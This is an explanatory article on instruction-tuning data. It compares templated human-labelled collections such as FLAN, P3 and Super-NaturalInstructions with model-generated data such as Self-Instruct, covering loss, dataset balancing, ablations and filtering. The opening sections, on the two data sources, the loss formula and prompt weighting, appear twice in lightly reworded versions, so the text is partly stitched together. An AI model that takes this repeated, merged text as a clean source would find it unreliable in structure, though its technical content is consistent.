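# Templated human-labelled data and model-generated data for instruction tuning: coverage, quality and cost

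## Instruction data and the two ways of making it

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on instructions paired with the desired answers. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and pretraining fits it to a very large collection of web pages and other writing. A pretrained model holds a great deal of information but often fails to do what a user asks. Instruction tuning largely corrects this, but it requires thousands, sometimes millions, of requests with good answers.

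Developers have two main ways of getting so many examples without writing them all by hand. They can make templated data by taking datasets that researchers have already labelled and putting each row into a template, a human-written sentence pattern with slots, so that the row reads as a request with its answer. Google did this in 2021 for its model FLAN (Finetuned Language Net). Developers can also make model-generated data by having a language model write both the requests and the answers, as a group led from the University of Washington did in 2022 with the Self-Instruct method. The two kinds of data differ in the range of requests they cover, how often the answers are right, their price, and what a model learns from them.

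### From continuing text to following requests

Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and on a web page the text after a request can be something other than its fulfilment. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced FLAN, gives an example. Asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, the untuned model wrote "The dog runs after the cat", which is a reasonable continuation but not a translation. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text that didn't end properly.

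Users could get around the problem by presenting a task as unfinished text. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021) gives the example of asking a model to judge a film review. The user writes a sentence that quotes the review and stops just before the verdict, then sees whether the model adds "positive" or "negative". Such a prompt is called zero-shot if it contains only the task, and few-shot if a few solved examples come first. GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on several kinds of task. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is because prompts without examples look too little like the pretraining text.

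Instruction tuning trains a language model on many texts in which a request is followed directly by its fulfilment. The model still predicts the next token, but it learns that the likely continuation of a request is its fulfilment. Tuning is also much shorter than pretraining. FLAN's took less than 2% as many training steps, so most of what the tuned model can do must come from pretraining.

Wei and colleagues found that including instructions in the training data improved results beyond what practice on many tasks achieved alone. They tuned the same model with and without instructions and tested both versions on four kinds of task held out of training. The version tuned on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3, against 55.2 for the version tuned with instructions. The bare version was at a disadvantage because the test included instructions and its training had not. But another version,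 trained and tested with the dataset's name in place of an instruction, faced less of that mismatch and still averaged only 47.0.

### An instance and its loss

A training example, or instance, has an instruction, an optional input and an output. For example, the instruction might be "Translate this sentence to French", the input "The dog runs" and the output "Le chien court". The division between instruction and input is not fixed. Wang, Kordi and colleagues point out that "write an essay about school safety" can be one instruction with no input, or a general instruction to write an essay with "school safety" as its input. They allow both forms, and 35,878 of their 82,439 instances have an empty input.

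During training, instruction and input together form the prompt. The standard loss, the number that training tries to make small, counts only the output tokens. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write it as

$$L = -\,\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log p\left(r_i^{(j)} \mid P_i,\, r_i^{(1)}, \dots, r_i^{(j-1)}\right)}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

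where $P_i$ is the prompt of instance $i$, $R_i$ is its output, $|R_i|$ is the number of tokens in that output and $r_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th of them. In words: at every position in the output, look up the probability that the model gave to the correct token, given the prompt and the part of the output before that position. Take the logarithm and flip its sign, so that a probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs about 0.69 and one hundredth about 4.6. Then average over all output tokens. The prompt supplies context, but the model pays no penalty for failing to predict it.

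Templated data carries much less direct training signal per token than model-generated data, because the loss counts only output tokens and these make up a smaller share of the text. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) reports average lengths for a dozen instruction datasets. In Flan V2, a larger successor to the FLAN data, a prompt averages 356 tokens and an output 31, so the loss counts only about 8% of the text. In the Self-Instruct data, the averages are 42 and 29, so it counts about 41%.

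Researchers have not settled whether ignoring the prompt in the loss is best. Chatterjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which counting the prompt tokens helped when prompts were long and answers short, as in much templated data. They also tuned five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights for prompt and output tokens, producing 525 tuned models. The standard loss never had the best average score across five benchmarks, and the best weighting beat it by 6.55% on average, though I would not rely heavily on that figure.

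## Instruction data and the two ways of making it

Instruction tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on instructions paired with the desired answers. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and pretraining fits it to a very large collection of web pages and other writing. A pretrained model holds a great deal of information but often fails to do what a user asks. Instruction tuning largely corrects this, but it requires thousands, and sometimes millions, of requests with good answers.

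Developers have two main ways of getting so many examples without writing them all by hand. The first is to make templated data by taking datasets that researchers have already labelled and putting each row into a template, a human-written sentence pattern with slots, so that the row reads as a request with its answer. Google did this in 2021 for its model FLAN (Finetuned Language Net). The second is to make model-generated data by having a language model write both the requests and the answers, as a group led from the University of Washington did in 2022 with its Self-Instruct method. The two kinds differ in the range of requests they cover, how often the answers are right, how much they cost, and what a model learns from them.

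### From continuing text to following requests

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and on a web page many things besides its fulfilment can follow a request. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced FLAN. When they asked the untuned model to translate "The dog runs." into French, it produced "The dog runs after the cat", which is a valid continuation of the text. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) similarly found in *Self-Instruct* that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text that ran on without a proper end.

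Users could get a language model to do a task by writing the task as an unfinished text. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021) gives the example of classifying a film review. The user writes a sentence that quotes the review and stops just before the verdict, then checks whether the model continues with "positive" or "negative". This is called zero-shot prompting when the prompt contains only the task, and few-shot prompting when a few solved examples come first. GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on several kinds of task. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is because a prompt without examples looks too little like pretraining text.

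Instruction tuning trains a model on many texts in which a request is followed directly by its fulfilment, until the model predicts fulfilment as the likely continuation. The model is still predicting the next token. FLAN's tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as its pretraining, so most of what the tuned model can do presumably comes from pretraining.

Experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that the wording of instructions helps a model beyond the practice it gets on many tasks. They tuned the same model with instructions and on bare inputs and outputs. Averaged over four kinds of task kept out of training, the version with instructions scored 55.2 and the bare version 37.3. The bare version was at a disadvantage because it was first given instructions in the test. But another version, given the name of the task and dataset instead of an instruction in both training and testing,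 faced less of that mismatch and still scored only 47.0.

### An instance and its loss

A training example, or instance, has an instruction, an optional input and an output. For example, the instruction "Translate this sentence to French" with the input "The dog runs" would have the output "Le chien court". Some tasks can be divided between instruction and input in more than one way. Wang, Kordi and colleagues point out that "write an essay about school safety" can be an instruction with no input, or "school safety" can be the input to a general instruction to write an essay. They allow both forms, and 35,878 of their 82,439 instances have an empty input.

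During training, instruction and input together form the prompt. The standard loss, the number that training tries to make small, counts only the output tokens. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

$$L = -\,\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log p\left(r_i^{(j)} \mid P_i,\, r_i^{(1)}, \dots, r_i^{(j-1)}\right)}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

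Here $P_i$ is the prompt of instance $i$, $R_i$ is its output, $|R_i|$ is the number of tokens in that output and $r_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th of them. Each output token contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it, given the prompt and the preceding output tokens. This value is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half and about 4.6 for one hundredth. The loss is the average of these values over all output tokens. The prompt tokens provide context, but the loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts them.

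Because the loss counts only output tokens, two datasets with the same amount of text can differ greatly in how many tokens it counts. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, measured average prompt and output lengths in a dozen instruction datasets. In the templated Flan V2, a larger successor to the FLAN data, the average prompt is more than eleven times as long as the average output, so the loss counts only about 8% of the text. In the model-generated Self-Instruct data, it counts about 41%.

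Ignoring the prompt when computing the loss is popular, but it is not clearly the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which counting the prompt tokens helped when prompts were long and answers short, as they are in much templated data. They tuned five models on three datasets under many weightings of prompt and output tokens, producing 525 tuned models. The standard loss never had the best average score across five benchmarks, and the best weighting beat it by 6.55% on average. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage of the alternatives, because it compares one fixed loss with the best of 35 settings, chosen on the same benchmarks. In nine of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset, the gain was less than 5%.

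### One example of each kind

Templated data is made from rows in a table. For example, one row in a dataset of film-review phrases on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has the phrase "told in scattered fashion" and the label 0, for negative. A template puts a question about sentiment before the phrase and replaces the 0 with the word "negative". The left-hand example below comes from a copy of the FLAN data on the same site. The right-hand example comes from Wang, Kordi and colleagues, and GPT-3 wrote all of it.

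| | Templated data (FLAN) | Model-generated data (Self-Instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Did this review think positively or negatively of the movie?" | "What are some ways we can make our school more eco-friendly?" |
| Input | A viewer's review of a comedy about Elvis impersonators, seen on a plane and "so bad it actually made the flight seem longer" | None |
| Output | "negative" | Four tips: reusable water bottles, switching off lights, recycling, planting trees |

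The review has a gold label, a one-word answer that the dataset's makers recorded as correct. The school question is closer to what someone might type, but there is no recorded answer to check the tips against. It is also one of the good examples. Wang, Kordi and colleagues also print failures, including the instruction "The house on fire! go!", for which GPT-3's output was to fetch a pan from the kitchen and fill it at the tap.

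### Who wrote what

Instruction datasets differ in who wrote the instruction, who supplied the input, and who wrote the output. The labels "human data" and "synthetic data" don't separate these. The table lists all three for four datasets, two of which people wrote from scratch.

| Dataset | Who wrote the instruction? | Who supplied the input? | Who wrote the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (2021) | Researchers, as templates | Existing datasets | Existing datasets, mostly as gold labels |
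| Self-Instruct (2022) | GPT-3, from 175 human-written seed tasks | GPT-3, where there is an input | GPT-3 |
| Dolly (2023) | Employees of one company | The same employees, with Wikipedia for some categories | The same employees |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Crowd contributors | Crowd contributors, within the request | Crowd contributors |

FLAN's researchers wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets, about 620 in all, and took the answers from labels that other people had already paid for. Self-Instruct also needs some human writing. It starts from 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with a worked example, which the researchers and their labmates wrote to show GPT-3 what a task looks like. GPT-3 then generated 52,445 new instructions, about 300 per seed task. Both methods therefore produce a large dataset from a small amount of new human writing. The largest difference between them is the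 source of the answers, which is existing labels for FLAN and GPT-3 for Self-Instruct.

Even when a person wrote the output, they may not have written it as a reply to the instruction. For example, some FLAN templates reverse a task and ask for a negative film review, with a real review as the output.

The three answers can also differ within one dataset. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share, pairs human requests with model outputs. In one experiment, Wang, Kordi and colleagues kept their own instructions and inputs but had a stronger OpenAI model write new outputs.

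Having people write everything avoids most of these complications but takes more labour, which Bosma and Wei give as their reason for using templates. For Dolly, the data-software company Databricks asked its employees to write requests and answers in eight categories, seven of them from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work. The categories listed in the company's model card include brainstorming, summarization and information extraction. Contributors could not use generative AI or any website, except Wikipedia for certain categories. In *13th April 2023*, the programmer Willison (2023) wrote that 5,000 employees produced 15,000 pairs, and welcomed a training set that, unlike other recent ones, did not derive from GPT-3. OpenAssistant is larger, with 34,795 instances by Wang, Ivison and colleagues' count, many of them conversations with more than one turn. Its outputs are on average about seven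 times as long as those in Self-Instruct. Dolly and OpenAssistant are both still much smaller than the set of 82,439 instances that GPT-3 produced.

### Terms for testing and training

A held-out task is one that researchers keep out of training and use to test whether a model generalizes. The strictness of the test depends on what counts as a different task. Some earlier work excluded only the dataset used for the test. Wei and colleagues grouped their datasets into twelve clusters by task type and held out whole clusters. Before testing on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they removed every inference dataset from training, along with paraphrase detection because it is so similar. This separation is harder to guarantee with model-generated data, because nobody lists the tasks beforehand.

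ROUGE-L measures the overlap of two texts by their longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision $P$ is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the model's output, and recall $R$ is its length divided by the length of the reference answer. The usual score is $2PR/(P+R)$. If the reference is "the film is a bad one" and the output is "the film is bad", all four output words match, so $P = 1$, $R = 4/6$ and the score is 0.8. ROUGE-L is a rough guide to correctness, because the output "the film is good" states the opposite of the reference and still gets 0.6.

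Wang, Kordi and colleagues use ROUGE-L both to discard new instructions that resemble existing ones and to grade models on 119 held-out tasks. Untuned GPT-3 scored 6.8 out of 100 on those tasks.

Open requests, such as the one about the school, have no single reference answer to match, so researchers often report a win rate. This is the share of comparisons in which a judge, either a person or a model, prefers one model's answer to another's. Wang, Ivison and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, in random order so that position could not affect the result. The win rates rose with the number of different tokens in a model's answers, so a high win rate may partly reflect long and varied answers.

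Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a different and usually stronger model. The model that produces the data is called the generator. In the main Self-Instruct experiment, GPT-3 was both generator and student, so it had no stronger model to learn from. Alpaca, a 2023 dataset of 52,002 instances, applied the same idea with a generator that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. Training an open model on Alpaca is therefore distillation, and the student can learn what OpenAI's training taught the generator.

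### From 2021 to 2026

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre and Roberts (2023) credit FLAN with introducing instruction tuning. But Bosma and Wei wrote in October 2021 that others had trained on instructions before, and that FLAN was, to their knowledge, the first to do it at scale. Earlier that year, Mishra and colleagues had tuned a 140-million-parameter model on instructions with examples, while FLAN had 137 billion parameters. T0, an 11-billion-parameter model from Sanh and colleagues, followed soon after FLAN and used its own templates.

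In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT combined human-written answers with reinforcement learning from human ratings. Super-NaturalInstructions collected existing language tasks and paired them with human-written instructions. Self-Instruct appeared the same year, as did Unnatural Instructions, a similar project that generated its data with an already tuned model.

Google released the larger Flan collection in February 2023. That year, Alpaca and similar projects spread the use of model-generated data, while Dolly and OpenAssistant released open data written by people. Wang, Ivison and colleagues then combined the two approaches, training models on a mix of templated, human-written and model-generated data. By contrast, LIMA, another 2023 dataset, contained only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

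Some later work examines which tokens should count in training, regardless of their origin. Studies in 2024 and 2025, including one by Chatterjee and colleagues, re-examined how much weight the prompt should have in the loss. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (September 2026) considered how to jointly choose which prompt context to keep and which response tokens to train on.

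## Turning labelled datasets into instructions with templates

Wei and colleagues built FLAN's training data by gathering public datasets, sorting them by task type, writing templates for them and then balancing the mixture. Later teams followed similar steps but disagreed about how long an instruction should be and how many each dataset needs. Several teams also removed one step at a time to measure its effect, and some of their results conflict.

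### FLAN's datasets and templates

Wei and colleagues took their 62 datasets from TensorFlow Datasets, a library that stores public data in a common format. Of the twelve clusters, summarization has eleven datasets, translation has eight, and coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun or other expression refers to) has three. A miscellaneous cluster includes tasks such as answering maths questions and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

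Each dataset has its own ten templates, because datasets in the same cluster differ in small ways. A question about a "movie review" doesn't suit a review from Yelp, for example. Up to three of the ten use input inversion, which swaps a dataset's input and output to make a new task. The software then puts each row into one of the dataset's ten templates at random.

For example, one row of CommitmentBank, a small natural language inference dataset, contains a conversation in which a speaker describes riding an exercise bike and ends with "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The row also contains the hypothesis "she really enjoys it" and a gold label indicating that the conversation contradicts the hypothesis. The table shows this row formatted with three of FLAN's entailment templates.

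| Template | Prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Question after the text | The conversation, then "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that 'she really enjoys it'?", then the answer options | "No" |
| Labelled parts | The conversation marked as the premise, the claim marked as the hypothesis, then "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" and the options | "No" |
| Inverted | "Generate a context and a hypothesis." | The conversation and the claim |

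The first two templates word the same problem differently, while the inverted one sets a different problem and omits the gold label entirely. With the inverted template, the loss also covers a whole passage of human speech instead of one word.

A mistake in a template is repeated across the many rows that use it. In *FLAN 500*, a set of FLAN rows on Hugging Face, one inverted template is a request for an example of a "grad-school level question". The output is a question about measuring a marble with a balance and a graduated cylinder. It comes from a collection of easy school science questions, so "grad" is presumably a slip for "grade".

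The first two prompts include answer options because a language model answers in free text, while a classification dataset accepts only a few fixed answers. Earlier work on GPT-3 compared the probabilities of the permitted answers and took the highest. Wei and colleagues point out that this can go wrong when there are many ways to express one answer. A model that divides its probability among "yes", "correct" and "certainly" may give "yes" a lower probability than "no". They therefore ended each classification prompt with a list of the permitted answers, so that the model can match their wording.

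### Balancing datasets of different sizes

Some labelled datasets have hundreds of thousands of rows and others a few hundred. If training drew rows at random from the whole pile, the largest datasets would crowd out the rest. Wei and colleagues limited this in two ways. They kept at most 30,000 training rows from each dataset, and they set a mixing maximum of 3,000, beyond which extra rows do not make a dataset more likely to be drawn. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ rows and the mixing maximum is $K$, the probability of drawing from it is

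$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i, K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, K)}$$

Suppose three datasets have 500,000, 20,000 and 1,000 rows. With $K = 3{,}000$, they count as 3,000, 3,000 and 1,000, so training samples them in the ratio 3:3:1.

| Rows in dataset | Share with no limits | Share with only the 30,000-row cap | Share with the mixing maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 96.0% | 58.8% | 42.9% |
| 20,000 | 3.8% | 39.2% | 42.9% |
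| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 14.3% |

The rule makes the datasets' weights more even, but it repeats small datasets more often. Each row of the 1,000-row dataset comes up ten times as often as each of the 30,000 rows kept from the largest. The weights are still not equal, since CommitmentBank, with only 200 training rows in FLAN, gets one fifteenth of the weight of any dataset with 3,000 or more.

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) used a much looser rule for T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. A dataset with more than 500,000 rows counts as 500,000 divided by the number of its templates, so one with a million rows and ten templates counts as 50,000. Smaller datasets count in full. None of the three datasets in the table exceeds 500,000 rows, so they would keep their raw proportions.

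FLAN's tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. Prompts were limited to 1,024 tokens and outputs to 256. Inputs in most summarization datasets average more than 1,024 tokens, so Wei and colleagues trained the model on summarization but did not test it on that task.

### Holding out whole clusters

Wei and colleagues held out whole clusters, so they tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested. "FLAN" is therefore a family of models trained with the same recipe. For the model they tested on reading comprehension, they also held out the overlapping cluster that combines reading comprehension with common sense. Webson and colleagues instead trained a single T0 and held out four types of task: inference, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses).

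Neither method keeps test material out of pretraining. Wei and colleagues searched FLAN's pretraining text for sequences, usually of around 13 words, that also appeared in the test sets. In the first round of ANLI, an inference dataset built from Wikipedia, all but 14 of the 1,000 test examples had such an overlap. But 97.3% of the overlaps were in the background passages and not in the hypotheses, so the model had mostly seen only the passages. Across all the datasets they checked, they found no tendency for FLAN to do worse on examples without overlap.

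On these tests, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw solved examples. It did much less well on tasks already written as unfinished text, beating its own untuned version on only three of seven such common-sense and coreference tasks. Instructions may even reduce accuracy on tasks like these. Webson and colleagues retested T0 on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most likely continuation of a passage, and found that dropping the instructions raised its median accuracy from 33.65% to 57.93%.

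### Later collections

P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, came from BigScience, an open research project with more than 950 participants. Almost 50 of them wrote it using the software described in *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). A contributor opens a dataset, types a template with slots for its fields, and immediately sees the result on real rows. One entailment template, in simplified notation, is "If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?" A separate list turns the numerical labels 0, 1 and 2 into "yes", "maybe" and "no". For the exercise-bike row, the output would be "no".

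The project's guidelines required natural language that an adult without special training could understand. The output had to contain only the answer, with any lead-in such as "The answer is" moved to the prompt. In early experiments, prompts that did not list the valid answers tended to do worse, so the organizers encouraged contributors to list them in some prompts. The organizers also asked for five to ten prompts per dataset, or more, with varied wording. Another contributor reviewed each prompt before it was added. By January 2022 the pool had 2,052 prompts for 170 datasets.

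Webson and colleagues trained T0 on part of this pool. They encouraged creative prompts as well as formal ones because they wanted the model to handle unfamiliar wording. In one prompt, the writer poses as an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts. The underlying dataset only labels pairs of questions as duplicates or not.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) has far more tasks but only one instruction for each. It contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types, and 576 of the tasks are not in English. Each instruction is meant to define its task completely, and where they could, contributors reused the directions that a dataset's makers had given to their human labellers. The definitions average 56.6 words, compared with 24.8 in P3 and 8.2 in FLAN. Most come with a few examples of correct outputs and a few of incorrect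 ones, each with an explanation.

It reached this size partly because its 88 contributors used more than finished datasets. Some turned the intermediate steps of old labelling projects into tasks, such as rating the quality of questions that other workers had written. Others made up artificial tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string of letters. Every submission went through automatic checks and then review by one or two experts, typically for four to six rounds over several days. Crowdworkers then commented on the English instructions, and one of the researchers revised them. To stop large tasks from dominating, the team kept at most 6,500 instances per task.

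Wang, Mishra and colleagues used this data to train Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model. They held out 119 English tasks for testing, which the Self-Instruct researchers later used to evaluate their own models, and dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, leaving 757 for training. Tk-Instruct scored 9.9 ROUGE-L points higher than the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. Part of that lead may come from format, since Tk-Instruct was trained on answers in the style of these datasets and extra words lower ROUGE-L scores. Human evaluators, though, rated its answers at least as good as the reference in 77% of cases.

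Flan 2022, Google's larger collection, combines the original FLAN data, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions. Longpre and Roberts describe additions of dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data, the last of which has outputs that include step-by-step reasoning. The templates also vary more than FLAN's. Some put the instruction before the solved examples, others put it after them, and some leave out the answer options.

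| | FLAN | P3 | Super-NaturalInstructions | Flan 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 62 datasets | 170 datasets | 1,616 tasks | 1,836 tasks |
| Instructions | About 620 | 2,052 | 1,616 | Those of the other three, with hundreds of new templates |
| Average instruction | 8.2 words | 24.8 words | 56.6 words | Mixed |
| Balancing | Mixing maximum of 3,000 | T0's 500,000-row rule | At most 6,500 instances per task | A weight for each source |

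The sizes in the first row are not directly comparable, because each project defined a task differently. Super-NaturalInstructions can make several tasks from one dataset, where FLAN would write several templates and count the dataset once. All four projects also reuse labels from earlier datasets, including any wrong ones, and mostly cover the kinds of problem that language researchers chose to study.

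### What instructions, tasks and templates contribute

An ablation removes one part of a training procedure and retrains the model to see whether that part matters. When Wei and colleagues removed FLAN's instructions, scores fell much more on some kinds of task than on others. They fell from 56.6 to 25.5 on questions that the model must answer from memory and from 30.7 to 15.0 on translation, but only from 56.2 to 50.5 on inference. The version with dataset names in place of instructions scored 60.2 on inference, higher than FLAN, largely because of a high score on CommitmentBank. CommitmentBank's test set has only 56 examples, so a single answer changes that score by almost two points.

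In another experiment, they held out inference, common-sense reasoning and questions answered from memory, then trained on one to seven of the other clusters, adding one at a time. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Because they added the clusters in a fixed order, from the most datasets to the fewest, the experiment can't show which cluster helped most. It also can't fully separate the effect of more task types from that of more datasets.

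Wei and colleagues also kept the same seven clusters and compared training on one dataset per cluster with training on up to four. Using up to four improved the held-out average by almost 10%. They also tried one, four and ten templates per dataset. The number of templates made very little difference with one dataset per cluster and none with four. This surprised them, because they had written ten templates to stop the model from overfitting to particular wording.

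Webson and colleagues got a different result for T0. They trained versions with no prompts, one prompt per dataset, all the prompts for each dataset's original task (5.7 on average), and those prompts plus ones for inverted and other altered tasks (8.03 on average). Going from one prompt to 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread between differently worded test prompts on 7. Adding the altered tasks raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on 8. Because this last step adds both prompts and tasks, it doesn't show which helped.

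The wording of P3's prompts may explain the disagreement. Ten short rephrasings of one question give a model little new information, while a prompt about merging posts on Quora puts the problem in a different setting. Webson and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not test it. The two models also differ in size and design, so the number of templates may matter more for some models than others.

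T0's researchers also increased the number of training datasets, from 39 to 49 and then to 55. The median rose on all five held-out datasets at both steps. The spread between prompts, which shows how sensitive the model is to the phrasing of a request, narrowed on only one of the five at the first step and two at the second.

### Removing parts of Flan 2022

Longpre and Roberts repeatedly tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, the Google model on which T0 is also built, leaving out one ingredient of Flan 2022 each time. They tested the resulting models on tasks in the training data and on two held-out benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. MMLU has 57 multiple-choice exams in subjects such as science and business. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks on which a much larger Google model had done worse than the average person. The table gives zero-shot scores.

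| Training data | Tasks in the training data | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Flan 2022 | 73.8 | 50.3 | 26.2 |
| Without added input inversion | 73.8 | 41.7 | 18.4 |
| Without balancing the sources | 71.2 | 45.4 | 15.1 |
| Without few-shot templates | 72.5 | 47.3 | 27.6 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 73.3 | 47.5 | 18.2 |

Input inversion swaps a task's input and output, so that the model sees some code, for instance, and must write the question that the code answers. Removing it caused the largest drop on MMLU, from 50.3 to 41.7, and no change on tasks the model had trained on. This makes sense if inversion mainly helps by widening the range of tasks. But the size of the drop is hard to explain, because Longpre and Roberts added new inverted tasks only to the dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data, with three for every ten ordinary examples. FLAN, P3 and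 Super-NaturalInstructions already contained inverted tasks.

The same base model scored 46.1 on MMLU after tuning on P3 alone. Without the added inversions, the much larger mixture scored lower even though it includes P3, which is another reason for caution. The ablation is reasonable evidence that inversion helps on new tasks, but the 8.6-point drop probably isn't a reliable estimate of its effect in general.

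Few-shot templates also have mixed effects. Longpre and Roberts first wrote that training on a mixture of zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts gave stronger performance in every setting, by 2% or more. The abstract of their published conference paper changes this to "equivalent or stronger". The table fits the weaker wording, since removing the few-shot templates slightly raised the zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard. The templates matter much more when the test prompt contains solved examples. Removing the templates lowered the few-shot score on MMLU from 52.4 to 38.7.

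To weight the sources, Longpre and Roberts started from an equal mixture and removed one source at a time. Removing Super-NaturalInstructions, which supplies more than 1,500 of the tasks, lowered the MMLU score by only 0.5 points. The drop was 1.6 points without the original FLAN data, which has 62 datasets, and 2.6 points without the part of P3 that FLAN lacks. The number of tasks in a source is evidently a poor guide to its value. Longpre and Roberts then set the final weights partly by intuition, giving about 46% to the FLAN data with its dialogue and programming additions, 28% to P3 and 25% to Super-NaturalInstructions.

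### Whether small models benefit

Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped only large models. They tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks and tested them on held-out task clusters. The two largest improved substantially, while the three smallest did worse than their untuned versions. They suggested that learning the 40 tasks might use up a small model's entire capacity, whereas a large model would have enough left over to learn to follow instructions in general.

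Later results count against that explanation. Webson and colleagues found gains on held-out tasks with both 3-billion- and 11-billion-parameter models. Longpre and Roberts then tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,873 tasks, and only the smallest model's MMLU score peaked before the largest numbers of tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model was still improving with more than forty times as many tasks as had supposedly used up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model.

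Webson and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that P3's prompts are more varied than FLAN's, and the other is that the models differ in design and pretraining. FLAN's base model processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next. T5 has a separate component for processing the prompt, and it was pretrained mainly to fill in missing pieces of text, with next-token prediction added afterwards.

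A result from Longpre and Roberts favours the second explanation. They tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the original FLAN collection, without P3, and it scored 41.4 on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give about 25. So a small model can apparently learn something general from FLAN's data if it starts from the right pretraining. This evidence is indirect, because FLAN's small models got worse on a different test. A direct test would tune both kinds of model, at the same size, on both sets of prompts. Webson and colleagues left that to future work.

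## Having a language model write the instructions and the answers

Templates can only produce requests for tasks that already have a labelled dataset. To go further, Wang, Kordi and colleagues had GPT-3 write the tasks as well as the answers. Their method, Self-Instruct, prompts GPT-3 with a few existing instructions to write new ones and add examples to each. Simple filters remove repeats and malformed text, and the instructions that pass can be used in later prompts. Most later methods keep this outline but change the contents of the prompt or how the results are filtered.

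### From seed tasks to new instructions

Of the 175 seed tasks, 25 are classification tasks, where the answer must come from a small fixed set. The researchers tried to make the seeds varied because the seeds influence what GPT-3 writes. For instance, a prompt that contains coding tasks makes new coding tasks more likely.

For each prompt, the software draws eight instructions at random from the pool, six written by people and, for variety, two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds. GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so the prompt is written as an unfinished numbered list. The list is headed "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends just after the label for task 9. GPT-3 continues it until it stops by itself, reaches a length limit or gets to task 16, so one prompt gives at most seven new instructions.

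One instruction that GPT-3 wrote is "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels." The instruction still needs an input and an output to become a training example.

### Writing the input first or the label first

GPT-3 next labels the new instruction as classification or non-classification. The prompt for this step contains 31 seed instructions, each followed by the correct label. For example, detecting hate speech in a Reddit thread is classification, while explaining how to do an exercise is not. The vowel task has no small set of possible answers, so it is non-classification, like 78% of the generated instructions.

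For these tasks, GPT-3 writes the input first and then the output. The prompt shows worked examples from other tasks, such as a list of numbers followed by the same list sorted, and ends with the new instruction. For the vowel task, GPT-3 wrote "hello" as the input and "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2" as the output.

For classification tasks, writing the input before the label produced unbalanced data. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. Almost every example would then have the same label, and a model trained on this data could reach a low loss by always giving that label. Wang, Kordi and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one, so that the grammar task gets both a correct sentence and a faulty one.

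This resembles input inversion, except that the student still trains in the usual direction, from sentence to label. The label is not a gold label, since nobody checks that the supposedly faulty sentence has a fault. The reversal only partly fixed the problem of unbalanced labels, which the researchers still mention among the method's limitations.

### Rejecting near-duplicates and malformed text

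A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction in the pool is below 0.7. Suppose GPT-3 later wrote "Given a word, find out its length and its number of consonants." It and the earlier instruction each have twelve words, eleven of which match in order, so precision and recall are both 11/12 and the score is 0.92. The filter rejects the new instruction, so it never appears in a later prompt or in the training data.

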